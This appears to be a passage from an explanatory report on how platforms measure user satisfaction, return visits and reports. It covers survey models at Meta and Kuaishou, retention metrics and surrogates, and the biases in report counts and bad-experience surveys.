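| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

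If all three figures come from the same test data, either column implies that users said about 39% of videos matched their interests, or roughly 393 in every 1,000. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule labeled 369 as matches, 178 of them correctly, while the new model labeled 411 as matches, 260 of them correctly. This is a clear improvement, but over a low standard, because the old rule was less accurate than labeling every video a mismatch, which would have been correct 61% of the time.

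Social Media Today reported that Meta's alignment with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to "more than 70%". The increase looks like more than 20 percentage points because the first figure is the old rule's precision and the second is the new model's accuracy. Precision rose by about 15 points and accuracy by about 12.

In the final ranking, Meta modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. It also uses the predictions earlier, to help choose which videos become candidates. This earlier use matters because a boost can't help a niche video that never reaches the final ranking.

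In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The rating changes are the most useful of these results because they come from people's actual answers. In its account, Meta doesn't give margins of error, the length of the tests, or its definition of total engagement.

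### Keeping a few answers from being swamped

Both of Meta's systems train a separate small model on survey answers. An operator could instead train the main ranking model on them, but the behavioural data would outweigh them. Each training example slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If thousands of examples of watching and skipping push a parameter one way for each survey answer that pushes it the other way, the answer has almost no effect. Giving each answer a much larger weight would let a few people abruptly change a model that serves everyone.

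EASQ, which Li and colleagues built for Kuaishou, uses separate parameters to learn from survey answers. It does this partly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from language models. LoRA leaves a large table of parameters unchanged and learns two thin tables whose product is added to it. If the large table is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin ones have a width, or "rank", of 8, training has to learn 16,000 numbers instead of a million, which is more realistic with so few answers.

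The model then splits into two branches. One predicts the order implied by users' behaviour, and the other predicts which of two videos would get the better questionnaire answer. Both branches receive *h* + *a*, where *h* is the output of the shared model and *a* is the output of the small addition, so each can use what the other has learned. To prevent either from overwriting the other's learning, training the behavioural branch doesn't change the parameters behind *a*, and training the satisfaction branch doesn't change those behind *h*.

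So far, the answers affect the final ranking only through *a*. To strengthen their influence, Li and colleagues add a further training goal based on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, another technique from language models. It takes pairs of videos for which the questionnaires indicate a preference and trains the main branch to put the preferred one higher. The push is strongest where the main branch separates the two videos less clearly than the satisfaction branch does. The full quantity that training minimises is:

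total loss = behavioural loss + λ₁ × satisfaction loss + λ₂ × DPO loss

The satisfaction branch is needed only for training. When a user opens the app, the main branch alone ranks the videos, and its output reflects both behaviour and survey answers. This saves computation but makes the system harder to audit, because the final ranking has no separate satisfaction weight to inspect. In offline tests, removing LoRA hurt results the most. Raising λ₂ also improved results in these tests, up to a point, beyond which the ranking got worse.

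Li and colleagues compared EASQ offline with other methods that learn from questionnaires. In one of the app's two settings, the share of lists with a preferred video in first place rose from 48.1% for the best competitor to 51.1%. In the other, the rise was smaller, from 46.9% to 47.7%. They then ran a seven-day experiment on 5.1% of the app's main traffic, comparing EASQ with the existing system:

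| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The answers moved in the right direction in both settings. Li and colleagues also interpret the extra time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". A week of data can't support that claim, because a more compulsive feed would also increase time in the app.

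### Engagement under another name

All three systems raised engagement, which might mean that satisfied people use a service more. It might also mean that the survey models mostly learned to predict engagement. Meta's two models take predicted engagement as an input, and Kuaishou's shares underlying components with a model trained on behaviour.

Suppose that a survey model uses nothing but engagement predictions, and comes out as:

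predicted satisfaction = 0.5 × P(like) + 0.3 × P(watch to end) − 2 × P(report)

Giving predicted satisfaction a weight of 2 in the value function adds 1.0 to the weight on likes, adds 0.6 to the weight on watching to the end, and subtracts 4 from the weight on reports. The operator could have made the same change without a satisfaction term. If two videos have identical engagement predictions, the model must give them identical satisfaction scores, even if one is clickbait that people regret watching.

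The survey is still useful in this extreme case because it gives the operator a basis for setting the weights. If people are often dissatisfied with videos that provoke comments, the fitted model will give comments a low or negative weight. An operator that chose its weights only to increase sessions might never discover this.

Real survey models are less limited because they also use information about the video and the user, but it is hard to tell from the published results how much this adds. Bakhshi and colleagues argue that answers about returning are largely independent of engagement, since their "mutual information" with each engagement signal is below 0.15. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If they used the standard units, 0.15 isn't negligible, since for two normally distributed quantities it corresponds to a correlation of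 between 0.4 and 0.5. Their argument also counts against the survey models, because the more independent the answers are of engagement, the less well a model built largely on predicted engagement can predict them.

Kuaishou's check on its questionnaire has a related problem. Li and colleagues showed that people who said they were satisfied with a video engaged with it more than average, and that dissatisfied people engaged less. This is good evidence that people weren't answering at random. But the survey is most valuable where its answers differ from what behaviour suggests, and checking for agreement can't show whether the answers are right in those cases.

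An operator could learn more by training a second model on engagement predictions alone. If the full model predicts new survey answers no better than the second, the survey data has only changed how engagement is weighted. If it predicts them better, the operator can survey people about videos on which the models disagree to see which is right.

### What a correlation of 0.2 buys

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual survey answers, though it could do better in certain cases. Squaring the correlation shows that the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. Given two videos chosen at random, such a model would correctly pick the one with the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (This figure and those below assume that predictions and answers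 both follow a normal distribution.)

A feed, however, shows only the best of a large number of candidates. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, about a fifth of that advantage carries over to the actual answers:

0.2 × 2.67 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations

If 60% of people are satisfied with an average candidate, a gain of this size would raise the figure to about 79% for the top 1%. For the top 10%, the gain would be 0.35 standard deviations, which would raise the figure to about 73%. So a weak prediction can improve a feed considerably, even though it is unreliable for any one video. Nearly three in ten of the top 1% would still receive a below-average answer.

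In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because predicted satisfaction is only one term in the score. If the final score has a correlation of 0.3 with predicted satisfaction, and the other terms add no information about satisfaction, the top 1% by final score will be only 0.16 standard deviations above average in satisfaction.

Some of the correlation may also be useless for ranking. People differ in how generously they rate videos, and a model can raise its correlation by learning who the generous raters are. But if a person's generosity adds the same amount to every candidate's score, it doesn't change the order of their feed. An operator should therefore measure how well the model distinguishes between videos for the same user, which is difficult when most people answer only one or two surveys. Several platforms also found that a single model's performance varied between types of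 content, such as cats and politics, so a model with an average correlation of 0.2 may predict much less accurately in the areas where mistakes matter most.

A single answer records someone's opinion imperfectly, which limits how well any model can predict the answer. If half the variation in answers were random noise, predictions that correlated at 0.2 with the answers would correlate at about 0.28 with the underlying opinions.

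### Intending to return and being glad to

Even a perfect prediction of a user's answer is only as useful as the question. "How likely or unlikely are you to return?" is about future behaviour. Someone who opens an app every night and regrets it the next day can truthfully answer "very likely", and so can someone who uses it daily out of habit, whatever they thought of the video.

Of Meta's three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to asking for a judgment of value, but it did not improve predictions of who would return. Bakhshi and colleagues treat this as evidence that their own question captures something distinctive. But if judgments of value don't help to predict return, the new question's advantage probably comes from something else, such as people's knowledge of their own habits. A less troubling explanation is that "worth your time" sets such a low bar that the answers contain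 little information.

The question also seems to capture some real value. Answers about returning for "more posts like this" correlate at 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth watching. When Meta ranked by the predicted answers, reports and "not interested" feedback fell, which would be surprising if the model had simply found more compulsive videos. Return is also linked to value in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but only loosely, since users keep coming back as long as a visit is worth more than nothing.

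Answers to the question about returning can predict whether users come back the next day, which is useful to an operator whose goal is retention. An operator that cares about welfare could also ask a random sample of users whether they are glad they watched the same video. The two goals conflict most clearly over videos that people expect to come back for but aren't glad they watched. A model trained only on the question about returning would boost those videos.

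## Measuring whether users come back

An operator's logs record whether each user returns, so return rates avoid the nonresponse bias of surveys. They also have an advantage over clicks, because users decide whether to open the app again after seeing what it gave them last time. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform". That definition assumes that returning is an active choice, but people also return out of habit or because a notification prompted them.

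### Different ways to count a return

Companies can measure return in several ways:

- next-day return: the share of one day's users who come back the following day
- 7-day and 28-day return: the share who come back within 7 or 28 days, or in some versions on exactly the 7th or 28th day
- sessions per user: the average number of visits in a fixed period
- time between visits: the average gap from one visit to the next
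- subscription renewal: the share of subscribers who pay for another period

Suppose 100 people try each of two services, A and B. At service A, 50 people come back every day for ten days and then leave for good, while the other 50 never return. At service B, 70 people come back once a week, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, and the other 30 never return.

| Measure | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
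| Back the next day | 50% | 0% |
| Back within 7 days | 50% | 70% |
| Back within 28 days | 50% | 70% |
| Back in the fourth week | 0% | 70% |
| Return visits per user in 28 days | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Average days between visits | 1 | 7 |

Service A does better on next-day return, visits per user and time between visits, though it has lost everyone by day 11. Its 28-day return is still 50%, because a single early visit is enough to count. Its short gap between visits is also misleading, because the average leaves out people who never came back. If both services charged by the month, A might renew some subscribers who had left but forgotten to cancel.

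Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that whether a survey model's predictions correlated with long-term retention depended partly on whether retention meant views or sessions, and over what period.

### Why Bing counted sessions

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user then rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first attempt had failed, and they clicked more on the ads, which looked relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had set share of queries and revenue per search as two of the company's main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement by the obvious short-term measures.

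To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare the groups. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it falls both when people find an answer quickly and when they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key component of its test for new features, reasoning that "satisfied users will come more". A session began with a query and ended after 30 minutes without activity.

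Total queries can rise even when sessions fall. If poor results raised queries per session by 12.5% and lowered sessions per user by 2%, total queries would rise by about 10% (1.125 × 0.98 ≈ 1.10). These figures are only an illustration, since Kohavi and colleagues don't give the change in sessions during the bug. Bad service can also change what people do long after it ends. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that exposed users to "a really bad experience", and the affected groups still hadn't fully recovered three months later.

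Sessions per user can also rise when people fail to find what they need. Someone who fails to find an answer at noon and tries again at two o'clock adds two sessions, but would have added only one by succeeding at noon. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way to identify a task.

### Why return is hard to measure

Changes in visiting habits take a long time to appear. Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a large recommendation platform in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022). Five months later, only about 2.3% of them (46,000 people) had become frequent visitors. In a ten-month analysis, the median time to make the change was 14 weeks. Some people changed within a month, while others changed gradually, with ups and downs.

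A user's return, like a rating of a whole visit, is also hard to connect to any one recommendation. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Alibaba's shopping search.

Detecting small effects requires large experiments. If 40% of users normally return the next day, the formula used earlier for surveys gives about 38,000 users per group to detect a rise to 41%, and 3.8 million to detect a rise to 40.1%. Large platforms can run experiments of this size because recording return visits costs them almost nothing, unlike collecting survey answers.

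Running the experiment for longer doesn't always help. The margin of error for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users)

As an experiment runs, more users enter it, which usually narrows the margin of error. With sessions per user, however, the standard deviation also grows relative to the mean, which widens the margin. Over 31 days at Bing, these effects nearly cancelled out, and the margin changed by less than 10%. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that an operator needs more users per day in each group to detect smaller effects on this metric.

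People who check an experiment early can also see trends that aren't there. In a 21-day experiment with no real effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of final results. As more data arrive, the running average drifts back towards zero. If the first result was negative, the team may conclude that users are learning to like the feature. Kohavi and colleagues show a convincing four-day upward trend from a test in which both groups saw the same version.

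### When short tests give the wrong answer

Effects on usage sometimes reverse over time. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, removing most quality penalties raised activity after one month but lowered it after two years. The largest effects came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show ads. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

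A three-week test would therefore have misled YouTube as well. In each case, the long-run result comes from a book rather than a published experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say how large Facebook's eventual decline was. YouTube's figures measure watch time, which can rise without users returning more often.

Kohavi and colleagues, by contrast, could not find one experiment at Bing in which a statistically significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change. They advised against extending tests that were clearly negative after a couple of weeks, and an operator that followed this advice might have abandoned YouTube's demotion. These findings may be compatible, because search-engine tests typically last weeks and the reversals seen elsewhere took months or years. Reversals may also be most common for changes that trade an item's immediate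 appeal against its quality, which is where operators most need a measure other than clicks.

Holdouts that last for months can catch such reversals, but they deny some users changes that the company believes are improvements, and they produce results only after the company has made many other decisions. People also delete the browser cookies that identify them, so the same person may later appear as a new user. Reusing the groups can also bias the next experiment. After one 47-day test at Bing, the groups kept behaving differently for about three weeks, even though they now saw the same version. Bing addressed this by reassigning users for each experiment.

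### What happens without ranking

Some of the longest experiments on whether users return compare ranked feeds with roughly chronological ones. Besides the 2020 experiments mentioned earlier, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook test in which time spent fell 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts per day.

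These public figures are for time spent or posts seen. Cunningham and colleagues say the platforms reported that users returned less for months or years, but give no numbers for the drop. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds used many other signals and the chronological ones typically kept some filters for quality and variety.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made stronger claims in September 2026, when Australia was consulting on a law that would force platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Mosseri told a press briefing that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. Constantin objects that Australian legislators regard engagement and time on the platform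 as the harm, so they want engagement to fall.

That reply doesn't address the claim about satisfaction, and lower satisfaction would be a real harm to users. But Constantin's report gives no satisfaction figures, survey question or length of test, and it doesn't establish whether Instagram assigned people to the chronological feed at random. If the figures describe people who chose to switch, those people may already have differed from other users.

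Mosseri also said that brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Constantin answers that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. The experiments can't settle this, because they change the feed for some viewers while everyone else keeps posting as before. A chronological feed isn't necessarily better for its users. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

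### Early signs of later return

An operator that can't wait months can look for early behaviour that predicts later return. Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate, as when a cancer trial measures tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that lengthy or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for long-term retention than quick ones.

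Wang and colleagues searched systematically for surrogates. They divided 20 weeks of logs into two-week periods and measured behaviour such as how often users finished items, repeated them, explored new topics and returned to the homepage. They then trained a model to use behaviour in the first two periods to predict which infrequent visitors would be visiting frequently at the end. Its AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is random guessing. Among users who started out equally active, it was between 0.57 and 0.63, so part of the model's success probably came from differences in how active users already were.

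Two kinds of behaviour stood out. One was the time between visits to the homepage. The other was the variety of topics, which Wang and colleagues measured by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of a user's items from each topic. An even split gives 0.69 across two topics and 1.61 across five.

Wang and colleagues put both surrogates into the reward that trained the platform's recommender. For variety, they multiplied the usual reward for an item by *e* raised to five times the change in entropy. This increased the reward by about 65% if the item raised entropy by 0.1, and cut it by about 39% if the item lowered entropy by 0.1. For homepage visits, they multiplied the reward by 11 if the user soon came back to the homepage and watched or read something properly.

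In live experiments, the variety reward raised a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and the gains grew during the test. The homepage reward raised visiting frequency, mainly among people who had previously visited rarely. These results are stronger evidence than the original correlations because the platform acted on the surrogates and measured what happened. But the variety test still used a proxy for long-term visiting, and the homepage reward directly counted early returns, so at least some increase in visits was to be expected.

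A good predictor of an outcome can fail as a target if it doesn't cause that outcome. Heavy users may see more topics only because they see more items, in which case showing other users more topics would not make them heavy users. Wang and colleagues argue that a pattern is more likely to be causal if it remains important across different samples of users, but a pattern produced by a hidden common cause could be just as stable.

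Zhang and colleagues try to address this problem at Alibaba by choosing the proxy whose increase through ranking should raise long-term purchases the most. In a 41-day test, their method raised the value of goods sold by 0.36% compared with a conventional proxy. However, the model estimates the effect from past behaviour, so it still depends on recorded user features to account for hidden causes. The outcome is also spending, which is even less closely related to users' welfare than whether they return.

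### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal method for combining several early signs into an estimate of a long-term effect. The method uses a historical dataset, which contains people's early behaviour and their later outcomes, and an experimental dataset, which contains their early behaviour and which version they received, but not their later outcomes, because those haven't happened yet.

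The operator uses the historical data to predict the later outcome from early behaviour, and this prediction is called the surrogate index. The operator then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and estimates the long-term effect as the difference between the two groups' averages.

Suppose that, in the historical data, each extra day of activity in the first two weeks adds 2 percentage points to a user's chance of being active six months later, and each extra topic adds 0.5 points. A new version raises the average number of active days by 0.1 but lowers the number of topics by 0.6. With a simple linear index, the estimated effect on six-month return is:

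0.1 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 percentage points

The new version increases early activity, but the index predicts a small loss. The team uses historical data to weight the two signs, so it doesn't have to decide by intuition which matters more.

The estimate is valid only if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing hidden affects both which version people receive and how they behave. Random assignment guarantees this.
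- Surrogacy: the new version affects the later outcome only through the early behaviour in the index. Once an analyst knows how a user behaved early on, knowing which version that user received adds nothing to the prediction.
- Comparability: the same early behaviour predicts the same later outcome in both sets of data.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend, and it can't be tested with the two data sets because neither contains both the version people received and their later outcomes. Facebook's experiment with quality penalties shows how the assumption could fail. More active users usually stay longer, so an index based only on activity in the first month would probably have predicted a long-term gain from removing the penalties. If clickbait was slowly reducing people's trust in the feed, the index would not have captured that effect. An index that included complaints or satisfaction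 might have done better.

Early behaviour may not be comparable over time if a company changes what drives it. For example, an active day may predict less about whether a user will come back once a notification can prompt it, where previously it came from the user's own interest.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that already had nine years of results. They hid the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and built an index from three other sites. With only the first six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's measured long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller. They recommend repeating such checks across many programmes to build a "library" of indices that have worked. Success with job training is little reason to trust an index of clicks and visits, but a platform could run the same check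 on its own finished holdouts by calculating an index from the first two weeks of each and comparing it with the eventual outcome.

### Returning for other reasons

Even a perfect forecast of return would leave open why people come back. Some open an app out of habit, before deciding whether they want anything from it. Others feel locked in, because their contacts, photos or playlists would be hard to move. Some fear missing out, like a student who checks a group chat every hour because the rest of the class does, but who would be happier if everybody stopped. The student's decision to return may be quite sensible, given what the others are doing, and still be no sign that the chat has improved anyone's life. (Deactivation studies, which pay people to leave a platform for a while, test this more directly.)

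People can also stop visiting because a service worked. Someone who finds a job has less need for a job site, and a chat assistant that fully answers a question may leave the user with no reason to ask again.

Notifications are easier to study than habit or fear because the operator controls them. Users may not have chosen the notifications they get. According to internal Meta documents in a 2023 court case cited by Cunningham and colleagues, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings".

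Suppose a service releases a version that sends more notifications, and tests it on two groups of 1,000 users:

| Users who came back within a day | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| After a notification | 40 (4%) | 90 (9%) |
| Unprompted | 360 (36%) | 350 (35%) |
| Total | 400 (40%) | 440 (44%) |

The service's return rate rose by a tenth, but the whole increase came from people who responded to a notification, and fewer people came back on their own.

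Unprompted return may have fallen even if people like the new version just as much. Ten users may have been about to open the app when a notification arrived and they tapped it, which would move them from one row to the other even though they would have returned anyway. To find out, the operator could turn notifications off for a random part of each group. If 38% of users then returned under both versions, users would be as inclined to return as before. If 38% returned under the old version and 36% under the new one, the notifications would be hiding a real decline. Reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about 36,000 users per group, so the groups in this example are far too small.

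Prompted visits can still be valuable. A user may want to be notified when a friend sends a message, while somebody who opens the app unprompted 50 times a day may regret most of those visits.

### Can return show what people value?

Some researchers think the timing of visits can help separate value from impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's AI research group, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build on Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between an impulsive self (System 1) and a reflective self (System 2). They argue that impulsive pleasures may bring people back briefly, but that people keep returning in the long run to a platform that is useful to them.

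In their model, every visit raises the chance of another one. The rate at which a user returns is:

rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁*e*^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂*e*^(−β₂*s*))

The sum runs over past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. The constant μ is the user's baseline rate of visiting. A visit full of moreish items has a high α₁, and a visit full of useful ones has a high α₂. The βs set how quickly each influence fades. In the model, β₁ is larger than β₂, on the assumption that the impulsive influence fades faster.

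Agarwal and colleagues mostly set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1 in their simulations. With these values, if a visit was equally moreish and useful, the impulsive pull to return starts out four times as strong as the useful pull. It falls to a fifth of the useful pull's strength after one unit of time and to about 1% after two. In this model, a quick return is therefore weak evidence of value, and a later return is stronger evidence. The platform can compare the timing of many visits with what the user saw each time to estimate which items are useful to that user, then rank those items first.

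The paper proves that this separation is possible in principle if the two influences fade at different speeds and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds, however, adapt to each user's history. In simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible value, while ranking by engagement achieved about half as much, even when moreishness and usefulness conflicted only slightly.

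The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these results show that the method can recover usefulness when the assumptions hold, but not that real people behave this way. The method may also need a lot of data. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app 20 times a day about 140 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from similar users.

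The model allows for impulsive returns but assumes that the impulse fades quickly because people get bored with content that gives them nothing else. In simulations where the two influences faded equally fast, the method could no longer separate them reliably.

A lasting habit would cause a worse problem, because the method distinguishes the two influences only by speed and treats the slower one as usefulness. If a habit of opening the app took months to fade, the method could count it as usefulness, and the platform would then favour the items that sustained it. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model and accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They argue that the method should at least point in a better direction than engagement does, because earlier studies found a positive correlation between usefulness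 and long-term retention.

This modest claim is plausible for clickbait, which disappoints people soon after they click, but less so for apps that people have used daily for years. Long gaps between visits are also ambiguous. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents a related model in which extended use depletes a user's interest, so a long absence may mean that the last visit offered too much rather than nothing good.

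The model also does not justify maximising the return rate itself. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could increase its daily users by making every visit leave them wanting more, so that the impulse to return never has time to fade. Before using their method, an operator could survey users to check that they regret the visits it attributes to usefulness less often than those it attributes to impulse.

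## Counting reports and other negative feedback

People who regularly return to a service may still object to some of what they see there. Most services let them report a post or an account, or use milder controls such as "not interested", hide, mute, block and thumbs-down. Unlike a return visit, a report concerns one post or account, so the operator knows what prompted it. But few users ever report anything, and the number who do depends heavily on how the service handles reports.

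### Reports per view, per session or per user

A service can divide its reports by views, sessions or users. Suppose that in one week 20,000 users have 50,000 sessions, view posts a million times and file 500 reports, each from a different user. The service could truthfully give its report rate as 0.05% of views, 1% of sessions or 2.5% of users.

Reports per view and reports per user can move in opposite directions. If a new ranking makes the same people scroll further, so that views rise by 20% and reports by 10%, reports per view fall by 8% while reports per user rise by 10%. Reports per view are useful for finding the posts people object to. To learn how often people run into trouble, it is better to divide by users, which also works for harassment in private messages, where there are no feed views to count.

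Operators must also decide which objections to include. Cunningham and colleagues class reports with other user controls, but note that filing one doesn't necessarily change what that user sees next. Milder controls, such as "not interested", often do change it. In the code Twitter published in 2023, one click on "not interested" cut the scores of that author's posts to a fifth for that user, and the penalty wore off over 140 days, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. Someone who only wants a better feed has little reason to file a report instead, so reports alone miss many objections.

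Users rarely give even the milder forms of negative feedback. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few per cent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts. A 2022 analysis found that Facebook users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. These counts also depend on design. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by showing a control on every item.

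Because reports are so rare, a launch test needs a lot of traffic. By the formula used earlier for surveys, detecting a 5% change in the report rate takes about 6,300 reports per group, or 12.6 million views at 5 reports per 10,000 views. Detecting a 1% change takes 314 million views per group, and more if a few users file many of the reports.

### From a bad experience to a report

Before a bad experience becomes a report, the user has to recognise it as a problem, find the button, believe that reporting will help and finish the form. Suppose that 40,000 of the million views in the example were bad experiences, and that users dropped out as follows:

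| Step | Share who continue | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Have a bad experience | – | 40,000 |
| Recognise it as something to report | 50% | 20,000 |
| Find the button | 25% | 5,000 |
| Believe a report will help | 20% | 1,000 |
| Finish the form | 50% | 500 |

Suppose the service then adds a step to the form, and only 25% of those who start it finish. Reports fall to 250 and the report rate halves, but the number of bad experiences stays at 40,000. A manager who sees only the report rate will think the service has become twice as safe. A more prominent button could have the opposite effect, doubling reports with no increase in harm.

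Counts of reports and removals can miss most bad experiences. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) gave a US Senate subcommittee figures from Instagram, where he had worked as a consultant after six years leading Facebook's user-protection teams. In surveys, 51% of users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content removed.

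People may decide that reporting is pointless when it rarely gets posts removed. If they then stop reporting, the report rate falls, which looks like an improvement. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* takes its title from the writer Jaclyn Friedman's description of what reporting online abuse feels like. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* found that Facebook had deleted over half of the hate-speech posts in its study before the group intervened. The group's own reports and appeals led to the removal of only a small share of the rest, and over a third of the original posts were still public after a month.

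The options on the reporting form also affect what gets counted. Bejar testified that, while he was at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break its rules. He said platforms often make users misdescribe what happened to fit the available categories. In September 2023, as far as he and the teenagers he knew could tell, Instagram still gave minors no way to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

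His team had earlier redesigned Facebook's form for teenagers to ask, in tested language, what was happening, how they felt and how strongly. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished it rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new version had more steps. Adding a step therefore doesn't always reduce reports if users find the step relevant. If equal numbers had started both forms, completed reports would have risen more than sevenfold, and a company trying to minimise reports would have judged the redesign a failure. These figures come from the person who ran the project, and he does not describe a control group.

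Companies can also save money by paying less attention to reports. An August 2019 Facebook note suggested cutting costs by reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts the company had detected itself and fewer appeals, according to Newslaundry's (2021) summary of an Indian Express story based on leaked documents. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that around the same time Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints, reduced the overall number of complaints and relied more on AI.

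Fewer user reports can make automated moderation look better. Platforms often publish a "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that they found before anyone reported them. If software finds 900 posts and user reports lead to 100 more removals, the rate is 90%. If removals from reports drop to 50, the rate rises to about 95%, even though the software still finds 900 posts.

Facebook answered such criticism by pointing to prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Facebook (2021) reported that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half, to 0.05% of views. A longer reporting form cannot lower this figure, so it is a useful check on the report rate. But prevalence leaves out everything the rules allow, and Bejar argues that this includes much of what distresses people.

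### Asking people about bad experiences

Surveys can reach people who never look for the report button. Meta uses its Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) to ask Facebook and Instagram users whether they have encountered problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. Surveys can also measure how bad an experience was. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, according to users, but no less common.

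TRIPS focuses on experiences that break Meta's rules. In June and July 2021, Instagram ran a broader survey based on its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It covered 22 issues and almost 240,000 users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate. Bejar helped bring the survey to public attention, and its slides later became part of a court case. In the slides, Instagram (2024) reports that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one issue in the past seven days. The share was 57.3% among those aged 16 and 17, and 31.2% among those aged 45 and over.

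The overall figure is easy to misread because the 22 issues include some that few people would report, such as seeing too many ads, the app crashing and feeling that not enough people see one's posts. Bejar's 51% appears to come from the same survey, so his finding that only 1% reported the content probably exaggerates how rarely people report serious harm. But Instagram asked each person about only five of the issues, chosen at random, so the share who experienced at least one of the 22 must be higher than the survey's figure.

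Rates for single issues are more informative, though they can also be unreliable. Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week, then lowered the figure to 13%.

The slides also help explain why reports miss so much. After a bad experience, people most often blocked or muted the account, and the next most common response was to close Instagram. Many of the worst contacts happened outside the feed. Of those who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in private messages.

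Instagram included a holdout group in the survey and aimed to detect differences of one percentage point. Users who had received six months of changes were less likely than the holdout group to have seen disturbing violence or to have had trouble posting, but more likely to have worried about their privacy. A single total for bad experiences could have hidden these opposite differences.

Both of these surveys belong to Meta, which decides what to publish. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, is an outside comparison based on a nationally representative panel of 1,965 people. For each service they use, panel members say whether, in the past 28 days, they had an experience that affected them negatively or saw content they considered "bad for the world". They also say whether they learned something useful or felt a meaningful connection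 with others, which a count of reports cannot measure.

Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* found that in the wave that ended in January 2025, 33% of X's users and 25% of Facebook's had seen content they considered bad for the world, the highest shares among 16 services. The two also had the highest rates of personal negative experiences. The index is less useful for following one service over time. Designing Tomorrow's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* found statistically significant falls in personal negative experiences on Nextdoor, Reddit, TikTok and Facebook after a year, but after nearly two years only Nextdoor's fall was significant.

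The people answering also change. The number of US adults using X each month fell by more than a quarter during those two years. The index covers only current users' experiences on a service, so its average could improve just because unhappy users left.

### False and coordinated reports

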